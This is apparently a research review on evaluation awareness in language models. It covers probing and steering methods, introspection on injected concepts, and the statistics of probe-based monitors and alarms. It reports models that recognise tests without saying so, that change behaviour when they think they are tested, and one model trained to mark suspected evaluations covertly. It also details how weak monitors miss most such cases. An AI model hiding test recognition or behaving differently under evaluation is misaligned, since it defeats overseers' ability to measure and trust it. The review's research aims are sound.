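The layer where a probe reads a fact best may not be the layer where the model uses it, and the model may not use it at all. Suppose a probe on an 80-layer model can tell tests and real use apart from layer 24 onward, but the model uses the distinction only at layer 50, to make its answer more cautious. The distinction stays in the residual stream afterwards, so the probe also does well at layer 70, and its accuracy could peak anywhere from layer 24 to layer 80. To find layer 50, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

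### Steering step by step

The usual way to do this is steering:

1. Compute a direction at one layer, for example a contrastive direction between tests and real use.
2. Run the model on a prompt and add a multiple of that direction to the activations at that layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run and the model write its answer.
4. Compare the answer with the unsteered one, and with the answer after adding a random direction of the same length.

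The size of the addition matters, because activations have different lengths at different layers. Heidari and colleagues therefore scale it by $m_\ell$, the typical length of an activation at layer $\ell$:

$$a'_\ell = a_\ell + \alpha\, m_\ell\, \hat v_\ell.$$

With $m_\ell = 5$, $\hat v_\ell = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a strength $\alpha$ of −0.4, steering adds (−1.2, −1.6), so an activation of (4, 3) becomes (2.8, 1.4) and its probe score falls from 4.8 to 2.8. In the paper's convention, this moves the activation toward "test".

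In the 80-layer example, steering would work at layer 30, because layer 50 has yet to read the activation, but not at layer 60. Success at layer 30 thus shows that some later layer responds to the direction. The depth at which steering stops working is better evidence of where the model uses the fact. That depth may still be too early an estimate if later layers cancel an early change, or too late if a direction related to testing simply makes the word "test" more likely near the output.

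Steering can also fail at a layer where a probe does well. A probe only needs a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt, and that direction may reflect a formatting difference that later layers don't use for the behaviour being measured.

### One layer or three

Nayan and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B (with reasoning on) one layer at a time, while the models judged whether chat transcripts came from evaluations. The largest change in AUROC was 0.017. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 together and measured three tasks, with these changes at a strength of 0.8 toward "test":

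| Task | Measure | Learned direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging 500 transcripts | AUROC | −0.123 | +0.009 |
| Harmful requests from HarmBench | share the model complies with | +0.075 | −0.025 |
| The stages_oversight prompts | "discrimination" | about +1 | about −0.19 |

Steering with the learned direction clearly has an effect, and it left general ability mostly intact, lowering scores by 3 percentage points on GSM8K and about 1 on MMLU. But the comparison with the random direction is weaker than it looks in the table. When Nayan and colleagues steered the other way, the random direction lowered the AUROC on transcripts from 0.676 to 0.608, almost as much as the learned direction, which lowered it to 0.601.

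It is also doubtful that the learned direction represents "this is a test". Steering toward "test" made the model comply with more harmful requests, but when Nayan and colleagues told 35 models in the prompt that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell by 4.8 percentage points on average. The third measure, "discrimination", rose to 0.945 while the model labelled every real-use prompt an evaluation, so the measure seems to reflect a preference for one answer more than an ability to tell the prompts apart.

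Nayan and colleagues conclude that steering has to cover several layers to work. Their comparison can't show this, because they didn't test single-layer and three-layer steering on the same model. The three-layer version may also be stronger. If the directions at the three layers are similar, three additions of 0.8 add up to 2.4 by layer 15, twice the largest strength they used at a single layer.

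AUROC is also a poor measure of steering because adding the same vector to every prompt tends to shift all the answers the same way, and AUROC doesn't measure such a shift. With three layers steered, the share of transcripts that Llama classified as evaluations rose from 78.7% to 85.2% for test transcripts and from 67.1% to 82.8% for real ones. If both shares had risen equally, the AUROC might hardly have changed. So an AUROC change of 0.017 doesn't show that steering had no effect on the three other models.

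### A sweep over layers and strengths

Heidari and colleagues also steered one layer at a time, but measured what the model wrote. They ran 1,000 MASK prompts at each combination of layer and strength, and GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 (no sign that the model thinks it is being tested) to 3 (the model adapts its answer because it thinks so).

| Model | Layers scored | Average without steering | Largest increase |
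|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | every fourth, 0 to 32 | 0.03 | about 1.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | every fourth, 0 to 28 | 0.07 | about 0.7 |
| Olmo3-32B | only between 22 and 40 | 0.06 | about 0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | every second, 0 to 62 | 0.04 | irregular |

The increases came from steering toward "test". Steering toward "real use" had no consistent effect, which is unsurprising because the averages were already close to zero.

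Qwen3-8B responded most, and only in a narrow band of layers. Single-layer steering had seemed to do nothing in this model and some others, but this response means that steering several layers isn't necessary. The two studies used different directions and strengths, but their results probably differ in large part because they measured different things.

Qwen3-32B broke down at large strengths, returning empty answers at some layers. Heidari and colleagues put the first breakdown at a strength of 0.8, but they also report many empty answers in a sweep that stopped at 0.6. They reasonably left these cases out of the averages, but this makes the model's profile hard to interpret, because a layer can look unresponsive when the strength needed to produce an effect there also breaks the model. The other three models did not break down in the range tested.

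A further weakness is that they report random probes as a control, but no steering with random directions. Since the steering direction comes from prompts that mention "an AI evaluator", steering could make the model talk about evaluation without changing how it interprets its situation.

The Olmo checkpoints give better evidence that a probe reading a fact and the model using it are different things. In the base version of Olmo3-7B, scattered layers responded to steering. After supervised fine-tuning, fewer layers responded, and these stayed the same in later stages. The largest steering effect kept growing over those later stages, even though the probe's direction hardly changed and its scores showed no consistent trend.

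The effect grew at every training stage only in the 7-billion-parameter model, although Heidari and colleagues don't limit their summary to that model. In Olmo3-32B, the response was strongest in the base version, weaker in the next two stages, and stronger again in the final reasoning stage. All of these effects were smaller than the weakest one in the 7-billion-parameter model. However, they scored only layers 22 to 40 of the larger model's 64, so they would have missed a stronger response in other layers.

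### Responsive layers and peak layers

Direct comparisons of the two depths in one model are hard to find. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Nayan and colleagues' probe worked best at layer 12, but they didn't steer that layer. They steered layers 4, 9 and 15 together, so it's unclear which of the three mattered. In the three other models, the probe worked best at layers 4, 23 and 4, but none of the single-layer experiments had a large enough effect to rank the layers.

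Heidari and colleagues used the same directions for probing and steering, so they could have compared the probing and steering curves layer by layer. They note only that both suggest supervised fine-tuning is the important stage. Readers would find the comparison difficult to make themselves, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of where the probes peak.

The difference between the layer that shows a fact and the layer that uses it is clearest for facts other than test context. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ackerman and Panickssery's authorship direction matched the text best at layers 4 to 6 but worked best for steering at layer 16. In Qwen3.8-27B, the role mark is readable in the last third of the network, but editing it there barely changes the answer.

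Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the probe predicts the model's behaviour on individual prompts. Across all layers and six models, the rank correlation between the probe score and the awareness score never exceeded 0.19, and in four models random directions did at least as well. At least 93.9% of the answers scored 0, which leaves little variation to predict. Still, a probe that separates tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 can be nearly useless for predicting which tests the model will comment on.

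### Reports on an injected concept

Steering can also create a new fact about the model's situation, namely that somebody has altered its activations. Researchers know which layer they altered, so they can distinguish it from the layers that respond to the change.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models for prompts such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the resulting vector at one layer, and asked whether the model detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and correctly identified the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It reported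 no injections in 100 trials without one.

When the concept was injected at later layers, the model sometimes named it without reporting an injection, or reported one only after using the word. In one trial it denied detecting anything, compared its state to "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. High injection strengths produced garbled text or answers dominated by the concept.

The best layer depended on the question even within this model. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a random word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said that the word was an accident, but it more often claimed the word as intended if Lindsey injected the matching concept into its activations on the text before the word. Injection worked best at a layer slightly past the midpoint and was ineffective at the layer two thirds of the way through.

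Lindsey computed and injected each vector at the same layer, so a peak at a given layer may reflect how well the vector represents the concept there as much as how well later layers can respond to it.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) measured when a model's response to an injected concept appears. They injected concepts at layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, during only the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection in the next turn, so anything it reported had to come from its stored activations for the earlier text. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access such activations, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9%.

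The answer can be followed through the network with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The "yes" emerged around layer 48, peaked at about layers 58 to 62 and weakened in the last two or three layers. The logit lens can only find information that is already in the form of an output word, so earlier layers may have represented the injection in another form.

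Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, reached a more sceptical conclusion with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Injecting at layer 0 seemed to let the model detect injections with 97% accuracy. But the injection also made the model more inclined to say yes to questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", and this shift closely matched the shift on the detection question at every layer and strength. The team then used questions that a general bias toward "yes" wouldn't help the model answer. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time with injection at layer 2, but no better than chance from layer 11 onward. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, again only when the injection was at an early layer.

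This problem could also affect the Qwen result. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used control questions with an obvious "no" and found shifts below 0.2 percentage points, but even a large push toward "yes" barely changes a probability that starts near zero. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 80. The same push would raise the probability of a "yes" on a control question from 0.001% to only 0.08%. However, without the explanatory document, the same injections multiplied the odds by just 1.5, so a constant push toward "yes" doesn't fit the results either. The model could also often pick the injected concept from a shuffled list, though this may only show that traces of the concept persisted.

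### Early, middle or late

The depths in these studies refer to different things, and one experiment measured two of them in the same model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the detection task with 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. Injection worked best at layer 37. To find the layers that respond to it, they replaced each later MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, lowering the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. When they instead copied outputs from runs with an injection into runs without one, only the output from layer 45 significantly raised detection.

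Layer 45 was still the most important after the injection moved from layer 37 to layer 29, so changing where the injection entered did not change where the model mainly used it.

Detecting an injected concept vector depends partly on units that normally promote the answer "no". The injection suppresses these units, and restoring 200 of them to their normal values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended on largely different mechanisms and worked better when the vector was injected at a later layer, presumably because it could then influence the choice of word directly.

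| Study | Task | Depth of injection | Depth of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | report and name a concept | best at about 0.67 | not measured |
| Lindsey | say whether a word was intended | best just past 0.5 | not measured |
| Macar and colleagues | report a concept | best at 0.60 | most important MLP at 0.73 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | report a concept from an earlier turn | 0.33 to 0.66, fixed in advance | "yes" emerges at about 0.75 |
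| Hahami and colleagues | find the altered sentence | best at about 0.06 | answer emerges between 0.13 and 0.63 |

An injection that works best two thirds of the way through the model does not conflict with a response that appears three quarters of the way through, because the first depth is where the injection enters and the second is where the model responds.

The failure of later injections in Llama is harder to reconcile with the rest. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a late injection leaves too few layers to carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer, while the disturbance fades. Their measurements fit this. After an injection at layer 2, the logit lens ranked the correct sentence number first in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Lindsey's detection task requires less of this processing, because the injection continues while the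 model answers, so it is already present at the tokens that produce the answer.

Having to carry information between tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen experiment also confined the injection to earlier text, and it worked with layers 21 to 42. The question about the intended word also confined the injection to earlier text, and its best layer was near the middle. Finding one sentence among ten may need more processing than saying yes, and an 8-billion-parameter model may be worse at this. Injection strength may also matter, since Hahami and colleagues used vectors of fixed length, which are relatively weaker at later layers if activations grow with depth. But they tried strengths up to 20 in the ten-sentence task, so strength is less likely to be the main reason.

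The differences between the tasks therefore explain only part of the conflict. Researchers could test whether the rest comes from the model or the question by giving Gemma3-27B the ten-sentence task, with injections at layers 2 and 37 scaled to the size of the activations at each layer.

### Finding the layer that uses a fact

Ordinary steering can't isolate one layer because the added vector stays in the residual stream. If $\delta$ is the vector added before layer $\ell$, the state after that layer is

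$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \delta + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1} + \delta),$$

and every later layer receives $\delta$ too. A narrower intervention changes only what layer $\ell$ reads:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1} + \delta).$$

Later layers then receive the consequences of layer $\ell$'s response but not $\delta$ itself. In the 80-layer example, the methods would give quite different results:

| Method | Layers with a positive result |
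|---|---|
| Probing | 24 to 80 |
| Steering, or swapping scores between prompts | up to 49 |
| Changing what a single layer reads | 50 |

Swapping replaces an activation's score with the score that another prompt produced, as in the experiments on the implied year. Unlike steering, it doesn't require researchers to choose a strength, and it is less likely to produce values far outside the model's normal range. Swapping a layer's output, as Macar and colleagues did, comes closer to showing which layer uses a fact. But a change in that output can also come from a different fact, so researchers have to connect the result to the direction that the probe reads.

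Supporting a claim that a model uses test context at layer 50 would require applying all three methods to the same prompts. These should be matched pairs of one test prompt and one real prompt on which the model behaves differently. Probes would show where the distinction is readable, and swapping its score at each layer would show where changing it stops affecting the answer. Changing the input to individual layers near that point would then identify which layers use the distinction. This last step should give the real prompt the test prompt's score and vice versa, with changes of the same size along random directions as a control.

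Suppose the model refuses 60% of the tests and 40% of the matched real prompts. If giving layer 50 alone the tests' scores raises refusals on the real prompts to 52%, that layer's response accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points. The other 8 would have to come from other layers or other directions. When several layers can each produce the same effect, changing one of them may have almost no effect. So if changing each layer alone made no difference, researchers would need to change groups of layers together before concluding that the model doesn't use the fact.

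## What depth profiles support in monitoring

Developers could use a probe for test context before a safety test to check whether the model represents the prompts as artificial. They could also use it while the model is running, to raise an alarm when the model represents a message as a test but its output doesn't mention this. A probe can be accurate enough for checking prompts but too inaccurate to be useful as an alarm, because checking prompts only requires an average over many of them, while an alarm has to be right about single messages.

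### Checking test prompts

Concern that models may recognize tests without saying so has already affected what developers publish. Anthropic left the full results of one test suite out of the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the safety report released with the model), as quoted in Willison (2025). The model had often said it suspected the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected that it had "maintained high unverbalized awareness across the board". With a reliable probe, the company could have measured that unverbalized awareness.

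Even a weak probe can compare two sets of prompts. If a probe separates test prompts from real prompts with an AUROC of only 0.66, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the average scores differ by about 0.58 standard deviations. With 100 prompts of each kind, the standard error of that difference is 0.14 standard deviations, so the difference is about four standard errors. Test designers could score several versions of a test and see which has an average score closest to that of real prompts.

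The depth profile hints at what to change. If the gap appears in the first few layers, wording and layout are probably enough to produce it, so rewriting the prompts may close it. A gap that appears only in late layers may depend on the situation the prompt describes, and new wording might not help. A flat profile doesn't hint at what to change, but it lets designers measure the gap at almost any layer.

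A small gap doesn't prove that a test is realistic, because the probe may miss the cue that the model uses. Devbunova applied both the standard and the paired probe to 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. The requests may look real to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or the probes, which were trained on exam questions and lines of dialogue, may not detect other kinds of test. Donnelly and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3.5-27B, expressed suspicion about the user's intent in 14% of its reasoning traces on HarmBench.

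### Whether a warning comes before the answer

How early a probe can warn depends mainly on which token it reads. A probe that reads the prompt warns before the model starts its answer, even if it reads a late layer. Reading an earlier layer saves less than one pass through the model, while generating a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes.

Depth matters more if the system must intervene. A system that detects a signal at an early layer can still steer the later layers in the same pass. At a late layer, it can still hold back the first word, but it may have to restart the pass to change how the model processed the prompt. In a 32-layer model, Bajwa and Poesio's probes for high-stakes situations and sycophancy detected best at layers 20 and 19, respectively, but steering changed the model's judgments most at layers 6 to 10. If the profile is flat, so that early layers detect about as well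 as late ones, the monitor can read an early layer and leave time for either intervention.

None of this helps if the model becomes suspicious about its situation only while it reasons. The probe then has to run during the reasoning, so it can detect the suspicion before the visible answer but not before the model starts generating text.

### Probe scores and voiced awareness

The case for an alarm is that models can recognise tests without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute figures for two Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in an evaluation unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

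Recognising a test can also affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code more often in tests than in real use. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The gap between tests and real use was still 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly reports that steering made a specially trained model behave more as it does in tests, without a proportional increase in how much it said about them.

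The rank correlation that Heidari and colleagues found between probe scores and voiced awareness, below 0.19 at every layer, looks worse than it is, because the models rarely said anything about being tested. If a share $p$ of the answers voices awareness, the correlation is roughly

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{12\,p\,(1-p)}\,(\text{AUROC}-0.5).$$

In Qwen3-32B, $p$ was about 0.053, so even a perfect probe could reach only 0.39. The observed maximum of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 for identifying the answers that express awareness.

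The comparison with random directions is more damaging, since they reached 0.134 in the same model (an AUROC of about 0.67). Only one other model, Olmo3-7B, beat its random baseline (0.159 against 0.124). The baseline is strict because it takes the best of ten random draws, but an alarm should beat it easily. Reading the last token of the finished reply instead of the prompt didn't help either.

Heidari and colleagues also tried a second judge that scored answers from 0 to 100. It gave positive scores to 57% to 67% of the answers from the fine-tuned Olmo models, so positive scores were no longer rare for those models, but the correlation still peaked at 0.17. However, this judge's high scores mostly went to answers that reasoned about an assigned persona. The researchers read 80 answers that it had scored highly and the stricter judge had scored 0, and only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation.

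These correlations between a probe's output and what the model says can't settle whether the probe detects unvoiced awareness. A good probe should flag cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't say so, which would lower the correlation. Testing the probe requires another way to determine what the model recognised.

### A model with known labels

Donnelly and colleagues built such a model from Qwen3.5-27B in three steps:

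1. They trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation.
2. They collected its answers to benchmarks and real conversations, keeping the benchmark answers with the symbol and the real ones without it. Another model then edited out any reasoning about tests or the symbol.
3. They trained it to imitate the edited answers, and then to prefer them to the originals.

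The finished model rarely discusses evaluation in its reasoning, and how often it prints the symbol depends on whether it is told that it is being evaluated. When a system message identified it as an X100 model, it printed the symbol on 5.0% of HarmBench prompts. Adding that the interaction was an evaluation raised the rate to 94.3%, and adding instead that it was not an evaluation lowered the rate to zero.

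Without such a statement, the symbol mostly tracks whether a question resembles an exam. It appeared more often on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test, but slightly less often where the model had suspected the user of evaluating it. Suspicion about the user's purpose is probably more important for safety monitoring.

The ten probes came from the original model, so they couldn't have learned what the symbol means. The best one had learned from places in the reasoning where that model was about to voice a suspicion. Read just before the new model starts to reason, it predicted the symbol with these AUROCs:

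| Prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks | 0.850 |
| WildChat, real conversations | 0.794 |
| Triggers, harmful tasks with hints of a test | 0.527 |
| EvalAwareBench, harmful requests with optional test cues | 0.512 |

The median is 0.661, and the probe fails to beat chance only on the two sets of harmful requests, where a safety monitor would need it most. The high score on BBH also means little, because the prompt's opening word, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

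Donnelly and colleagues also scored 12 neutral directions, choosing the layers in the same way. The 95th percentile of these scores was 0.692, higher than the best probe's score. This comparison is somewhat harsh because it takes the percentile on each benchmark separately and then the median across benchmarks, and few single directions would score that high on several benchmarks. Even so, it leaves little reason to trust a score of 0.661 as a sign of awareness.

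Directions from contrasting prompts did worse. The four that the researchers tested had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all were below 0.5 on real conversations. But a direction that poorly predicts when a behaviour will occur can still control it. One of the four, which uses the same 16 pairs as the probe of Heidari and colleagues, was the best direction for steering. Pushing the model toward "evaluation" at six layers raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate on real conversations from 14.8% to 0.9%.

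### Reading position matters as much as layer

For each probe and reading position, Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of the 64 layers on held-out reasoning from the original model. The best probe's results vary widely by position:

| Reading position | Layer chosen (0 to 63) | Median AUROC | AUROC on real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's message | 35 | 0.508 | 0.499 |
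| Last token before the reasoning | 51 | 0.661 | 0.794 |
| First token of the reasoning | 25 | 0.609 | 0.640 |
| Middle of the reasoning | 36 | 0.519 | 0.531 |
| End of the reasoning | 63 | 0.575 | 0.677 |

Only a few formatting tokens separate the end of the user's message from the start of the reasoning. They add nothing about the prompt, yet the AUROC on real conversations rises from chance to 0.794 across them. Perhaps the model prepares its response there and gathers what it needs from the earlier tokens. The layer also changes between the two positions, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from position alone. Scoring every layer at every position would show this.

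The chosen layer ranges from 25 to 63, so the study doesn't identify a single layer where this model represents a test. A monitor built using only the layer number from this study could easily perform no better than chance.

The modest scores could also come from simple cues. Another of the ten probes had a median of 0.687 at the first token of the user's message, when the model in a single-turn conversation has read only one word of that message. This was higher than the best result just before the reasoning.

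### The arithmetic of an alarm

Let $d$ be the distance between the average scores of true cases and other messages, in standard deviations. If both groups have normal scores of equal spread,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{share caught} = \Phi(d - 2.33),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$, and 2.33 is the cut-off that only 1% of the other messages exceed. For an AUROC of 0.8, $d$ is 1.19, so the alarm catches $\Phi(-1.14)$, or about 13% of true cases.

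Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are true cases. The alarm catches 13 of them and also goes off for 1% of the other 9,900, which makes 99 false alarms. Somebody who checks all 112 alarms will find that about one in nine is right. The results change with the probe and with how common the true cases are:

| AUROC | True cases caught | Correct alarms, 100 true cases in 10,000 | Correct alarms, 2,000 true cases in 10,000 |
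|---|---|---|---|
| 0.661 | 4% | 4 of 103 | 82 of 162 |
| 0.8 | 13% | 13 of 112 | 256 of 336 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50 of 149 | 1,000 of 1,080 |
| 0.99 | 83% | 83 of 182 | 1,665 of 1,745 |

Both base rates are realistic. In *claude knows when youre testing it*, jeibros reports that Anthropic's researchers found signs of unvoiced awareness in less than 1% of real conversations with Claude and in 16% to 26% of safety evaluations. These detection rates include false alarms and omit missed cases, but they suggest that an alarm is much more useful for reviewing test transcripts than for monitoring real users. Even in test transcripts, an alarm with an AUROC of 0.8 misses seven of every eight true cases.

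The share of true cases caught depends heavily on the assumption of equal spread. If the scores of true cases were twice as spread out as the others, an alarm with an AUROC of 0.8 would catch 41% of true cases at the same false-alarm rate. If they were half as spread out, it would catch 0.3%. Studies of alarms should therefore report the share caught at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. The cut-off also has to keep that rate low on new messages. If the rate rose from 1% to 3%, the 99 false alarms would become 297.

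### Developers' practice

Anthropic has published several methods for detecting unvoiced awareness. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring this awareness and on inhibiting the internal representations behind it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a web summary of the card, describes one tool as a version of the model trained to turn the activation at a single token into a short description. These descriptions can be made up, so Anthropic looks for a concept that recurs across several tokens.

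*Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the same card, gives the results. The internal evidence suggested that the model privately considered a test in about 29% of the transcripts. By turn, the figures were:

| Awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None detected | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Internal only | 6.5% |
| Voiced only | 0.8% |
| Internal and voiced | 0.3% |

The last two rows allow a rough check of the method. The model voiced awareness in 1.1% of turns, and the internal method clearly detected it in about a quarter of those turns (0.3% of all turns). That is four times its detection rate over all turns, so the method detects a real signal, but it misses most of the cases where the model says outright that it suspects a test. It may miss unvoiced cases just as often.

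Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Separating the two kinds of transcript is easier than knowing when the model recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried a contrastive direction built from a pair of sentences in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, one about a conversation with a user and the other about a simulated conversation for testing. Just before the reasoning, the direction predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of 0.555. They chose the layers themselves and used a different model, so this result doesn't show how well the direction works in Claude.

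Anthropic's researchers have also proposed a range of layers, from 38% to 92% of the way through the network, where they find the most useful representations with their Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say. Probes for other behaviours have used single layers of 80-layer models. Bajwa and Poesio mention layer 22 for deception and layer 31 for high-stakes situations. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by cross-validated accuracy on their training data.

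### One layer or several

Combining layers reduces the noise in the score. Suppose $k$ layers separate the classes equally well, and within each class the scores of any two layers have a correlation $r$. Averaging them increases the separation to

$$d_k = d\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}}.$$

Combining scores from six layers, each with an AUROC of 0.8, raises the AUROC to 0.83 if the scores correlate at $r = 0.7$ and to 0.90 if they correlate at $r = 0.3$. The share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 13% to 17% in the first case and to 31% in the second. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so combining layers spaced far apart should help more.

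*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) follows this approach in probes for statements that a model believes are false. The probes use six layers spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The simpler designs average separate probes from each layer, leaving out those that don't fit the training data well enough. The most complex design is a small transformer that learns how to combine layers and tokens. The best probes beat monitors that read only the text of the model's actions, by about one percentage point of AUROC or less on two benchmarks. But all four designs use the same six layers, so comparing them doesn't show what six layers add over one.

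Research on test awareness also provides some evidence. Donnelly and colleagues averaged the Jacobian lens over layers 24 to 58 of 64, a range they fixed without using their labels. The lens's best readout had a median AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.661 for the best single-layer probe. However, that readout was the best of 22 on the test data, and the lens differs from the probes in more than the number of layers.

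Averaging removes only errors that differ between layers. Devbunova's standard probe made the same format error at every layer reported, so combining those layers would repeat it. If a direction's sign changes with depth, the layers partly cancel out. Some layers should be left out from the start. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) built a probe for QwQ-32B from answers with exactly balanced letters. This makes the contrastive direction zero at the embedding layer, so the paper excluded that layer.

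A monitor that reads a single fixed layer needs less storage and is easier to check, since it stores one activation per token and has one direction to test or steer. When the depth profile is flat, using one layer loses little accuracy. For example, the error of Devbunova's paired probe on rewritten requests stayed between 4.8% and 7.2% from layer 8 to layer 31. But Bajwa and Poesio's results suggest that a monitor for several behaviours might need a different layer for each.

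The reliability of a fixed layer depends on the validation data used to choose it. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions in models that use tools, chose one layer per model by its accuracy at detecting unsafe responses, then froze it. The paper warns that its confidence intervals do not account for the search over layers. In one case, 3,491 of 10,000 resamples contained only one class. This almost exactly matches the 34.9% ($0.9^{10}$) expected if one class appeared in just one of ten groups of related scenarios and each resample drew ten groups with replacement. The choice of layer would then depend heavily on that one group.

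For test awareness, nobody has yet fairly compared reading one layer with reading a spread of six. Researchers could do this with Donnelly and colleagues' model. They could fix the layers in advance, use the same training data and reading position for both designs, and measure the share of symbols each catches at a 1% false-alarm rate on benchmarks that weren't used to choose the layers.
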